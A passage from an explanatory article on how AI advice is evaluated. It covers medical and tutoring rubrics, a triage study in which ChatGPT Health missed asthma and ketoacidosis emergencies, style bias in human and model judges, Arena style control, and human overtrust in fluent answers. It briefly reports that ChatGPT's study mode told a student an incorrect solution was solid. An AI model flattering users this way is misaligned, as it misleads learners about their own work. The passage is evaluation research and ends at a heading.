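All ten models scored higher on patient communication than on clinical decision-making. A good communication score is also a poor predictor of safety. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost the same on communication, but Kimi scored 23.5 points lower on safety and ethics.

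These categories group whole cases rather than the criteria within each case, so an answer to a patient communication case can still lose points for a factual error. Those cases may also be easier than the others. The table is therefore weaker evidence of a gap between tone and content than separate tone and content scores for the same answers would be.

The ten models also scored higher on assessing and diagnosing patients (median 59.1) than on planning and carrying out treatment (median 53.0).

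### Tutoring rubrics

For *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), subject experts wrote 15,220 criteria for 1,490 tutoring situations in science, mathematics and computing. In each situation, the model has to clear up a student's confusion, comment on a solution or give a hint. TutorBench uses the same scoring formula as HealthBench but with simpler point values. A critical criterion is worth 5 points, a minor one is worth 1, and a serious mistake subtracts 5.

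In one case, a student thinks that arctic foxes change colour because of the temperature. A good hint should correct this and point towards other factors, such as the length of the day. The following points and replies are made up:

| Criterion | Points | "Great thinking, you're so close! How might the cold change the fur?" | A friendly, correct explanation with the full answer | A friendly hint to compare daylight in summer and winter, since temperature isn't the trigger |
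|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the idea about temperature | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Points to another factor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Is encouraging | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives away the final answer | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **1/11 (9%)** | **6/11 (55%)** | **11/11 (100%)** |

The first reply sounds like a patient tutor but reinforces the misconception. Tone is worth only 1 point here, so it cannot make up for that error.

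Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored highest of the models that Srinivasa and colleagues tested, at 55.7% and 55.3%. Both models are more than a year old, and the scores would be low anyway because the researchers kept only situations in which at least three of five strong models had scored below 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on tone and on responding to students' emotions, while GPT-5 did better on truthfulness and on matching the student's level.

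Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Its verdicts agreed with those of human experts at a rate of 0.78, slightly above the experts' rate of agreement with one another, which was 0.75.

The tone of a tutoring reply is also easier to change with a prompt than its accuracy. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tested 11 small and medium-sized models on 17 questions from students learning to program robots. A revised prompt improved the replies' tone and formatting and made them more targeted. Scores on some criteria for particular kinds of question also improved, so the benefit went beyond style. But accuracy and actionability barely changed. A prompt that asks for better tutoring doesn't supply facts the model lacks, such as what a programming block does.

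### How long answers collect points

The denominator of these scores is fixed, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. Suppose a rubric has 20 positive points and a short answer earns 12 of them, or 60%. If a longer version adds ten suggestions and one happens to meet a criterion worth 4 points, the score rises to 80%. The other nine don't lower the score unless they meet a negative criterion.

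Srinivasa and colleagues saw the opposite problem when they tested ChatGPT's study mode, which is designed to guide students through a problem in conversation. It scored 46.9%, more than 8 percentage points below GPT-5 without study mode. Its replies often covered one step and then asked the student a question, which may be good teaching but earns little credit in a test that grades a single reply. Some of the lower score was justified, because study mode also told a student that an incorrect solution was solid.

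HealthBench Professional's length adjustment reduces the reward for adding material. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of mathematics tutoring, bases its criteria on the next step the student needs to take and penalises a reply that gives the whole solution. MMTutorBench's approach is more precise, because an overall length adjustment does not distinguish a necessary warning from padding.

### When ChatGPT Health named the danger and advised waiting

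Rubrics give partial credit for a good explanation, but a patient with an emergency mainly needs to know whether to go to hospital. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) mainly tested triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care.

Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results. The researchers tested ChatGPT Health on each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to write an explanation of at most 150 words and then choose one of four levels of urgency.

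Half the vignettes had a single correct level, which three physicians had set using clinical guidelines. The results for these were:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
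| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health missed 33 of the 64 emergencies, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It was also too cautious with 83 of the 128 patients who could have stayed at home. It told most of them to book an appointment and sent none to the emergency department.

Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health correctly called the raised carbon dioxide level "an early sign you're not ventilating well", which is alarming. But it then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended waiting for an appointment.

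The other five were cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood. ChatGPT Health identified the condition but described it as early or mild, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency. All five misses occurred when the message included test results. When the message contained only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended hospital for all 16 patients.

The asthma reply would score well on a general list of indicators, since it names the problem, explains the evidence and says when to see a doctor. A HealthBench rubric could include a large penalty for failing to send the patient to hospital, but the explanation would still earn some points. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the reply as a failure because the patient would have stayed at home.

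ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not help identify these errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues told their reviewers that it averaged 79.3% for correct recommendations and 76.1% for wrong ones. Among responses to the same vignette, confidence had no clear relationship to accuracy.

### Two scenarios behind the 52%

The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios, asthma and ketoacidosis. One reviewer of the study objected that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because varying details such as race had little effect on the recommendations.

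In reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Including them lowers its miss rate from 33 of 64 emergencies (52%) to 33 of 192 (17%). Both rates depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the product would miss a real emergency.

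The difference between the two groups is more informative than either percentage. A stroke is recognisable from its symptoms at a single moment, but the asthma patient was in danger because of how the attack was developing. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the product struggled when a case had an "element of time".

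### Does the answer format cause the errors?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold. The company also said it built the product for conversations with several turns, according to Medical Economics. The test prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

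In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested this objection on five newer models, using 17 scenarios of their own. With the original restrictions, the models chose the correct level 63.6% of the time. When the researchers wrote the messages as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 70.1%.

The effect was much larger in a separate experiment on the asthma case. The researchers kept the medical content the same and changed only the form of the answer, with 25 attempts in each cell:

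| Model | Sent to emergency care when choosing a letter | Sent to emergency care in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that a forced choice can make a model look more dangerous than it is. But the results nearly reversed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original study's prompts, which also force a choice. GPT-5.2 then recommended emergency care in all 32 responses, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis. Removing the restrictions from those prompts helped some models and hurt others. The wording of the prompt matters, but forced choice alone does not explain the errors.

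It also does not fully explain the original asthma replies. ChatGPT Health wrote its explanations in ordinary sentences, and several told the patient that the attack did not seem immediately life-threatening. A patient who ignored the letter and read only the text would still have had reason to wait.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they could not repeat the test on it. Two of the models they tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also sorted the free-text answers into levels. The patient-style messages were still single messages. Even without the restrictions, the models chose the wrong level in about 30% of cases.

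The two teams also disagree about what would happen with real patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect the product to do no better outside the test, because patients leave out symptoms that a clinician would include. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask about missing symptoms in a real conversation, so the error rate could be higher or lower than in the test.

Later models have done better on a different set of cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on respiratory questions, with 150 responses from each. The table shows the 50 responses from each model to high-risk cases:

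| Model | Recognised all the warning signs | Recommended an acceptable level of urgency | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88% | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 72% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 68% | 62% | 22% |

For all three, the share of responses with an acceptable recommendation is only 4 to 6 percentage points below the share that recognised every warning sign. The totals do not show whether the same responses did both.

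### What an audit of the product can find

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their main test on 9 to 11 January 2026, within days of the product's launch. The underlying model, according to their log, was a small version of GPT-5. They tested the textbook emergencies on 27 January, and OpenAI may have changed the product by then. OpenAI has since upgraded ChatGPT's health answers with GPT-5.5 Instant, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports a 71% drop in incorrect health statements over two months. The 52% figure therefore describes how one early version handled two conditions.

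Testing the finished product can also reveal faults that a rubric for the model's text would miss. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, 16 times each, and the banner never appeared for 10 of them. In one vignette, a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts and a possible method. The banner appeared all 16 times when the message contained only this description, but never when it also included normal test results.

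## Whether human and model judges can separate style from content

Most of the scores for coaching, teaching and medical advice came from a person or a model that judged the quality of each answer. A judge has a style bias if it counts length, confidence or polish as quality of content, which makes advice with an expert tone look better than it is.

To measure how much style sways judges, researchers change the style of an answer while keeping its content the same, or damage the content while keeping the style. In 2023 and 2024 they found strong biases in people and models. Newer models no longer show some of these biases, but a change of tone can still reverse their verdicts.

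### Long answers with errors against short correct ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and corrected the answers by hand where necessary. Some answers were about 100 words long and others about 50. Some contained factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes typical of English learners. Crowd workers, experts and models then compared the answers in pairs.

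Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess. A rating rises with each win and falls with each loss, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other:

expected share of wins for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

| Answers | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
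| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct but with grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

GPT-4 rated long answers with minor errors 110 Elo points above short correct ones, which means it would prefer the flawed answer about 65% of the time. It also rated correct answers in poor English below answers with major errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The experts ranked the correct answers in poor English far above those with major errors.

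GPT-4's preference for the longer answers is partly reasonable. The prompt included level of detail as a criterion, and the minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. A 100-word answer with three such errors may still contain more good advice than a 50-word answer with none. GPT-4's low rating of answers with bad grammar is harder to defend.

The crowd workers hardly distinguished between the answers. Their ratings for the long answers ranged only from 1015 to 1091, whatever flaws those answers had.

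### How assertive wording hides errors

A confident tone can also make people less likely to notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowd workers marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked a sample of answers more carefully themselves.

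The crowd workers missed some factual errors in every condition, but more when the answer was assertive. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd workers believed the cautious answers contained more.

Other people rated the answers for assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. Training on such quality ratings could therefore make models more assertive. The study offers only preliminary evidence that this happens. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's model, Command 52B, at the same rated quality. But the two models also differ in size and in the rest of their training.

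### One wrong fact or a sarcastic tone

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had four model judges score answers overall and on each of five criteria. Across the models that wrote the answers, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with the style score, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness.

This does not prove that the judges decided by style, because a judge that likes an answer for other reasons may also give it a good style score. A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers changed all the answers of one model in a single respect and had a judge score them again:

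| Change to the answers | Fall in the overall score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible, with the same claims | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The comparison is slightly uneven, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error affected only one fact. Still, most people would rather get correct advice sarcastically than wrong advice politely. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

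### Fifteen versions of the same idea

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, built a larger test from 600 research ideas in published papers. DeepSeek-V3 wrote versions of each idea, 15 in all:

- Some kept the substance and changed the style, for example by making the text wordier, grander or more confident.
- Some changed the substance by removing the supporting detail, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information.
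- Some did both, such as a hollow idea in visionary language.

Model judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji and colleagues calculated three measures from these scores. The Style Bias Index is how much the score changes with style when the substance stays the same. The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance gets the higher score. The Adversarial Win Rate is the same share for harder pairs, in which the good idea is written in plain language and the weak one in persuasive language.

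The formula for the Style Bias Index compares both the restyled version and a simple paraphrase with a plain version of the idea:

index = average of |(restyled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)|

The plain score cancels out, leaving |restyled − paraphrase|. If the paraphrase gets a 6 and the confident restyled version gets a 7, the result is 1 whatever the plain version got. Because the index takes an absolute value, it also counts random changes in a judge's scores as bias.

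The four general-purpose judges had an average index of 0.57. They recognised the better substance in 50% of pairs and preferred the good, plain idea to the weak, persuasive one in 55%. Individual judges differed widely. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the good idea in 94% of the harder pairs and Llama-3.1-8B in 1%.

Ties count as failures, so a rate of 1% does not mean that Llama almost always preferred the weak idea. A judge that gives everything the same score gets 0% on both rates and a perfect 0 on the Style Bias Index, so a judge can pass a test of style bias by ignoring content as well as style. In one setting, OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had an index of 0.08 but did not recognise the better substance in any pair.

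The index probably overstates the bias somewhat. Style affected the clarity score most, and a clarity score should depend on the writing. The rewriting also sometimes changed the substance. People who checked a sample found the same substance in about 93% of the pairs, but in 87.5% of those with the most promotional style. They judged only 82.5% of those promotional pairs equal in quality.

### Whether newer judges still have the bias

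None of those judges was among the strongest models of 2026. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two older ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each judge chose which of two answers was better, before and after the researchers added something that should not affect the choice. The researchers prompted the judges to ignore the order and length of the answers.

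Judges sometimes change their verdict even when they receive the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted these changes. If a judge reverses 10 of 100 verdicts after a change of style and 3 of 100 after a plain repetition, the effect of the style is 7. The newer judges differed from the older ones in some respects but not in others:

- **Order:** Swapping the two answers reversed 37 and 21 of 100 verdicts by the older judges, but at most 6 by any of the newer ones.
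- **Padding:** GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. All five newer judges punished it, often so strongly that they rejected the better answer when it was the one with padding.
- **Emotional tone and invented citations:** The newer judges reacted to these as strongly as the older ones.

The next table shows how often judges chose the better answer before and after padding or an emotional rewrite, averaged over the tests:

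| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 84% |

The newer judges lost at least as much accuracy as GPT-4o. But both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry or tearful rewrite can make an answer less clear, so some of the reversals may be justified. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, as we would expect if only some had made the answer less clear. The experiment shows that current judges react to tone, but it didn't test whether tone can make them prefer a false answer to a true one.

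Other evidence suggests that newer judges mark down false answers. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), judges scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10, using a detailed rubric that emphasised correctness. A factual error lowered the average score given by GPT-5.1 from 9.20 to 3.38 and the average given by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 8.96 to 3.22, while padding did not raise scores.

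These errors may have been easy to spot, however. The researchers report that they kept only flawed answers that GPT-4o had scored highly, usually at least 9, but GPT-4o later gave the answers with factual errors an average score of 4.00. The selection cannot have worked as they describe, at least for this kind of flaw.

The direction of length bias also depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred answers with added filler, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. All of them usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete. *WorldPM* (2025) found that models trained to predict human preferences gradually lost their bias towards length as training scaled up.

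Cheaper judges can reintroduce old biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. These cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the newer judges. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical one chose it 42% of the time, down from 99%. Two of the eight are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, these two changed 26 and 27 of 100 verdicts, while Qwen3.8-27B itself changed 6.

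### Model judges overrate feedback that covers a lot

A judge can be accurate about facts and still disagree with the people who receive the advice. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared how six models and 321 Japanese high-school students rated the same model-written feedback. The students answered biology questions and rated the feedback from 1 to 3 on six criteria, such as how easy it was to understand.

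The feedback came in six types. One gave only indirect hints, and the others added keyword emphasis, concrete steps, advanced material, encouragement or coverage. Coverage feedback gave all the information a student needed to reach the correct answer.

The researchers counted every case in which a model's score differed from the students' average by at least 1 point, half the length of the scale:

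| Model | Large differences | Model's score too high | Too high on coverage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65 | 65 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68 | 61 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 89 | 32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84 | 83 | 32 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 55 | 54 | 23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 21 | 20 | 11 |

Nearly all the large differences were overestimates, and about 41% of the overestimates concerned coverage feedback, only one of the six types. The models also tended to give high scores to feedback that used arrows and symbols to connect concepts. Some justified a high score by citing agreement with the teacher's explanation, which the models had not been given.

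The smallest model had the fewest large differences but was not the best judge. It mostly gave middling scores, and its ranking of the feedback barely correlated with the students', while GPT-5's ranking had a correlation of 0.71.

The students' ratings don't measure accuracy or learning. Comprehensive feedback may help students more than they think, especially if they find it tiring to read. The averages are also imprecise because this analysis used 658 student evaluations of up to 222 pieces of feedback, or about three per piece.

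Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about any coverage score given by a model. Advice scores higher on coverage when it includes more, and model judges seem to favor such advice even when they are rating something else, such as how easy it is to understand. If a model rates both the coverage and the quality of an answer, both scores may be high simply because the answer is long, and the quality score would then do little to confirm the coverage score.

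Furuhashi and colleagues did not test whether a model can tell if feedback mentions a particular point, which is an easier task. A model may therefore count the indicators covered correctly, even where that count is a poor guide to how useful the advice is. Researchers could check how well coverage reflects usefulness by having recipients rate a sample of the answers and comparing their ratings with the coverage counts.

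### Separate scores and fact-checks

One way to reduce style bias is to ask for a separate score for each criterion. Wu and Aji did this by having judges compare the same answers for accuracy, for helpfulness and for language. The table shows how the short correct answers fared against the long ones with minor errors:

| Judge and question | Correct, 50 words | Minor errors, 100 words |
|---|---|---|
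| GPT-4, overall | 1096 | 1206 |
| GPT-4, helpfulness | 1009 | 1248 |
| GPT-4, accuracy | 1158 | 993 |
| Experts, accuracy | 1040 | 1044 |
| Crowd workers, accuracy | 963 | 1036 |

GPT-4 detected many of the errors, but its overall verdict gave more weight to the extra detail. When accuracy was rated separately, GPT-4's ratings reflected the errors it had detected, but crowd workers still rated the answers with errors as more accurate.

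Hosking and colleagues showed people some answers paired with the wrong question. This made the answers irrelevant but no less true, yet people marked more factual errors in them. A bad overall impression seems to have made people judge the facts more harshly, and a good impression could make them more lenient. A separate accuracy score is therefore useful only if the judge checks the facts.

Giving a judge sources is one way to help it check content. Ji and colleagues repeated their test, giving the judges the titles and abstracts of 50 relevant papers for each idea. Across the four general-purpose judges, the average Style Bias Index fell from 0.73 to 0.32. But the Substance Recognition Rate also fell, from 54% to 44%, so the judges became less sensitive to both content and style.

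This was a weak test of fact-checking. An abstract can show that an idea is not new but rarely that its logic is flawed, and the judges could give a score without checking any claim. This problem does not arise in the medical tests where specialists rate the possible recommendations in advance.

Warning the judges about style hardly helps. When Ji and colleagues told them to consider its influence, the Adversarial Win Rate rose only from 55% to 57%. They then trained a small model to identify each text's style and list what the judge should discount, which raised the rate to 90%. With a general-purpose model that lacked this training, the rate reached 85%, but the Style Bias Index rose to 1.00, apparently because the judges overcorrected. The trained model may do less well with styles it was not trained to recognise.

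### Testing a judge with paired texts

Researchers can test a judge on pairs of texts like these before they rely on it. The pairs have to include differences in substance as well as style, or a judge that gives every text the same score will pass.

A test also has to add the style change to the better answer in some pairs and to the worse answer in others. Lukassen and colleagues found that adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. The model was avoiding the citation in both cases, so a test that added citations only to worse answers would have made this bias look like good judgement.

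### Style control in preference rankings

Rankings based on votes face the same problem, but in these rankings researchers can estimate the effect of style and subtract it. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group behind the site, introduced a method for making this correction, called style control.

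It extends the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds terms for the differences in length and formatting:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in lists) + …

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that A wins, so they are 0 when both models are equally likely to win. LMSYS calculates each style difference as (A − B) / (A + B), then rescales it in standard deviations. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. The method estimates each γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. If a model does better against the same opponent when its answer is longer, the γ for length goes up.

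In a made-up example, model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and the γ for length is 0.25.

1. A's log-odds are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.
2. Length accounts for 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 of this, which leaves about 0.16 for the difference in strength.
3. If both answers were equally long, A would win about 54% of the votes.

On the usual rating scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 27.

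LMSYS estimated a regression coefficient of 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for each of lists, headers and bold text. After it controlled for all of these, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for emoji and for positive or negative tone.

In the experiment reported in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained the same base model. People then compared the resulting models with one another and with NVIDIA's own trained version. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Without style control, NVIDIA's version scored 1,182 and the best agent-trained model scored 1,161. With style control, the scores were almost equal, at 1,095 and 1,094.

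### When style is useful to the reader

Style control treats length and formatting as separate from quality, but a longer answer may be better because it is more complete. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Style control would attribute part of that benefit to length. Formatting can help too, since a numbered list makes a recipe or an exercise plan easier to follow.

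In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena. They controlled for formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. A one-standard-deviation increase in vocabulary variety raised the odds of winning by 16.8%, which would turn an even chance into about 54%. The increase was 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length.

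The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but the adjusted rankings did not clearly agree better with outside tests of ability. The adjustment may have removed credit for some real quality, since an answer that makes more separate points probably also uses a wider range of words. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, because the raw one shows which answers people prefer and the adjusted one shows how far that preference depends on the features it adjusts for.

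Style and content are hard to separate in some fields. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' preferences, includes a term for whether an answer cites sources. A citation can make an answer look authoritative, but a clinician can also use it to check a dose.

A second round of Huang and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to separate style from content. The agents received the votes on their models and had three more days to improve the models. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had been giving very short answers, and its median length grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's version to 35 points below. The longer answers may well have been better, since 61 tokens leave little room for an explanation. But the single length term in the style control may not fully correct for such a large change. Across all ten models,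 improvements in people's ratings were not clearly related to improvements on tests of ability.

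## How readers judge fluent advice

Raters hired to compare models know to look for faults, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually reads one answer and decides whether to believe it with nothing to compare it with. Researchers have studied this decision by showing people good and bad answers and asking how much they trust them. In one experiment, people trusted doubtful medical answers about as much as doctors' answers. In another, accuracy affected trust far more than tone did. Much of the difference between these results probably comes from how easily a layperson could spot the errors.

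Psychologists studied people's reactions to generic content and to impressive delivery long before language models existed.

### One personality sketch for 39 students

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer describes meeting a night-club graphologist who said his work had a scientific basis because his clients confirmed his readings of their handwriting. Forer also reports an experiment on how well such confirmation indicates that a reading is accurate.

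Forer gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself". Most of the statements came from a news-stand astrology book.

The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, and five a lower score, for an average of about 4.3. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. All but one student agreed that they were self-critical.

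Forer calls such statements universally valid because they are true of almost everyone. The students were therefore mostly right that the statements described them, but they mistakenly thought the questionnaire had revealed something about them in particular. A skater makes the same mistake by taking "keep your body straight" as a sign that the coach has understood the jump.

The students' opinion of the questionnaire hardly depended on how well the sketch fitted them. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2 but the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that people are more easily misled when they judge a whole sketch than when they judge each statement separately.

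Three weeks later, after the students had learned about the trick, Forer had 32 of them write down their ratings from memory. Half of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5 remembered a lower score. Researchers should therefore measure how much people trust an answer as soon as they read it.

Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, and *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews later research on it. Forer's experiment had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether people prefer a personal description when they can get one. Testing that would have required giving some students a sketch that a psychologist had written specifically for them.

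### A lecture without content

*The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) describes a 1973 experiment in which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly tested whether an impressive lecturer could leave an experienced audience satisfied that they had learned something from meaningless content. They hired an actor, gave him the name Dr. Fox and an invented biography, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. According to Armstrong (1980), the actor's hour-long talk consisted of false logic, contradictions, irrelevant jokes and references to unrelated topics, and was followed by half an hour of questions.

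Michael Fox gave his lecture to three audiences of 11, 11 and 33 people, according to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*. The audiences included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. In a questionnaire, they described the lecture as clear and stimulating, and nobody realised it was nonsense.

The original Doctor Fox study is small and has no comparison with a real lecture. It is also unclear what the good ratings meant. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several groups of students and again got good ratings. But they also asked the students directly about learning, and found that the students had enjoyed the lecture without believing they had learned anything.

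In a follow-up experiment, 207 students watched lectures that varied in both liveliness and content, then took a 26-item test. According to the summary in Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, students scored higher after lively lectures and after lectures with more content. Their ratings of the lecturer reflected the amount of content only when the lecturer was dull.

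### Medical answers that physicians doubted

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 100 online participants each. The journal NEJM AI published it in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, a website where patients ask physicians questions. They then had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, and the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

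In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a program had written each answer. Their guesses were close to chance, right 50% of the time for doctors' answers and for GPT-3's low-accuracy answers, and 53% of the time for its high-accuracy answers. They were roughly as sure of their wrong guesses as of their right ones.

In the second experiment, participants rated the answers without knowing the source:

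| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Found it trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants trusted the low-accuracy answers only 0.2 points less than the high-accuracy ones, and said they were about equally likely to follow all three kinds of advice. Length does not explain this, because all three kinds averaged between 40 and 47 words.

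However, the "low accuracy" group could include answers that no physician had called inaccurate. The physicians answered "yes" (3 points), "maybe" (2) or "no" (1) to whether an answer was accurate, and a total of 9 or less put it in the low group, so an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" would be included.

These physicians also knew that a model had written the answers, which seems to have made them stricter. Six other physicians rated GPT-3's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy, while three of the original four rated GPT-3's answers much lower. Some of the answers in the low group may have been no worse than the doctors'.

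The doctors' answers were not a high standard either. They were quick replies on a website, and one about taping an athlete's fingers has several typing errors. The experiment is good evidence that laypeople hardly notice the differences physicians see between short medical answers, but weaker evidence that laypeople trust dangerous advice as much as good advice.

In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had written them. The doctor label increased trust in GPT-3's high-accuracy answers but not in its low-accuracy ones. If this difference wasn't due to chance, participants could tell to some extent which answers were better.

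### Two gaps between readers and the model

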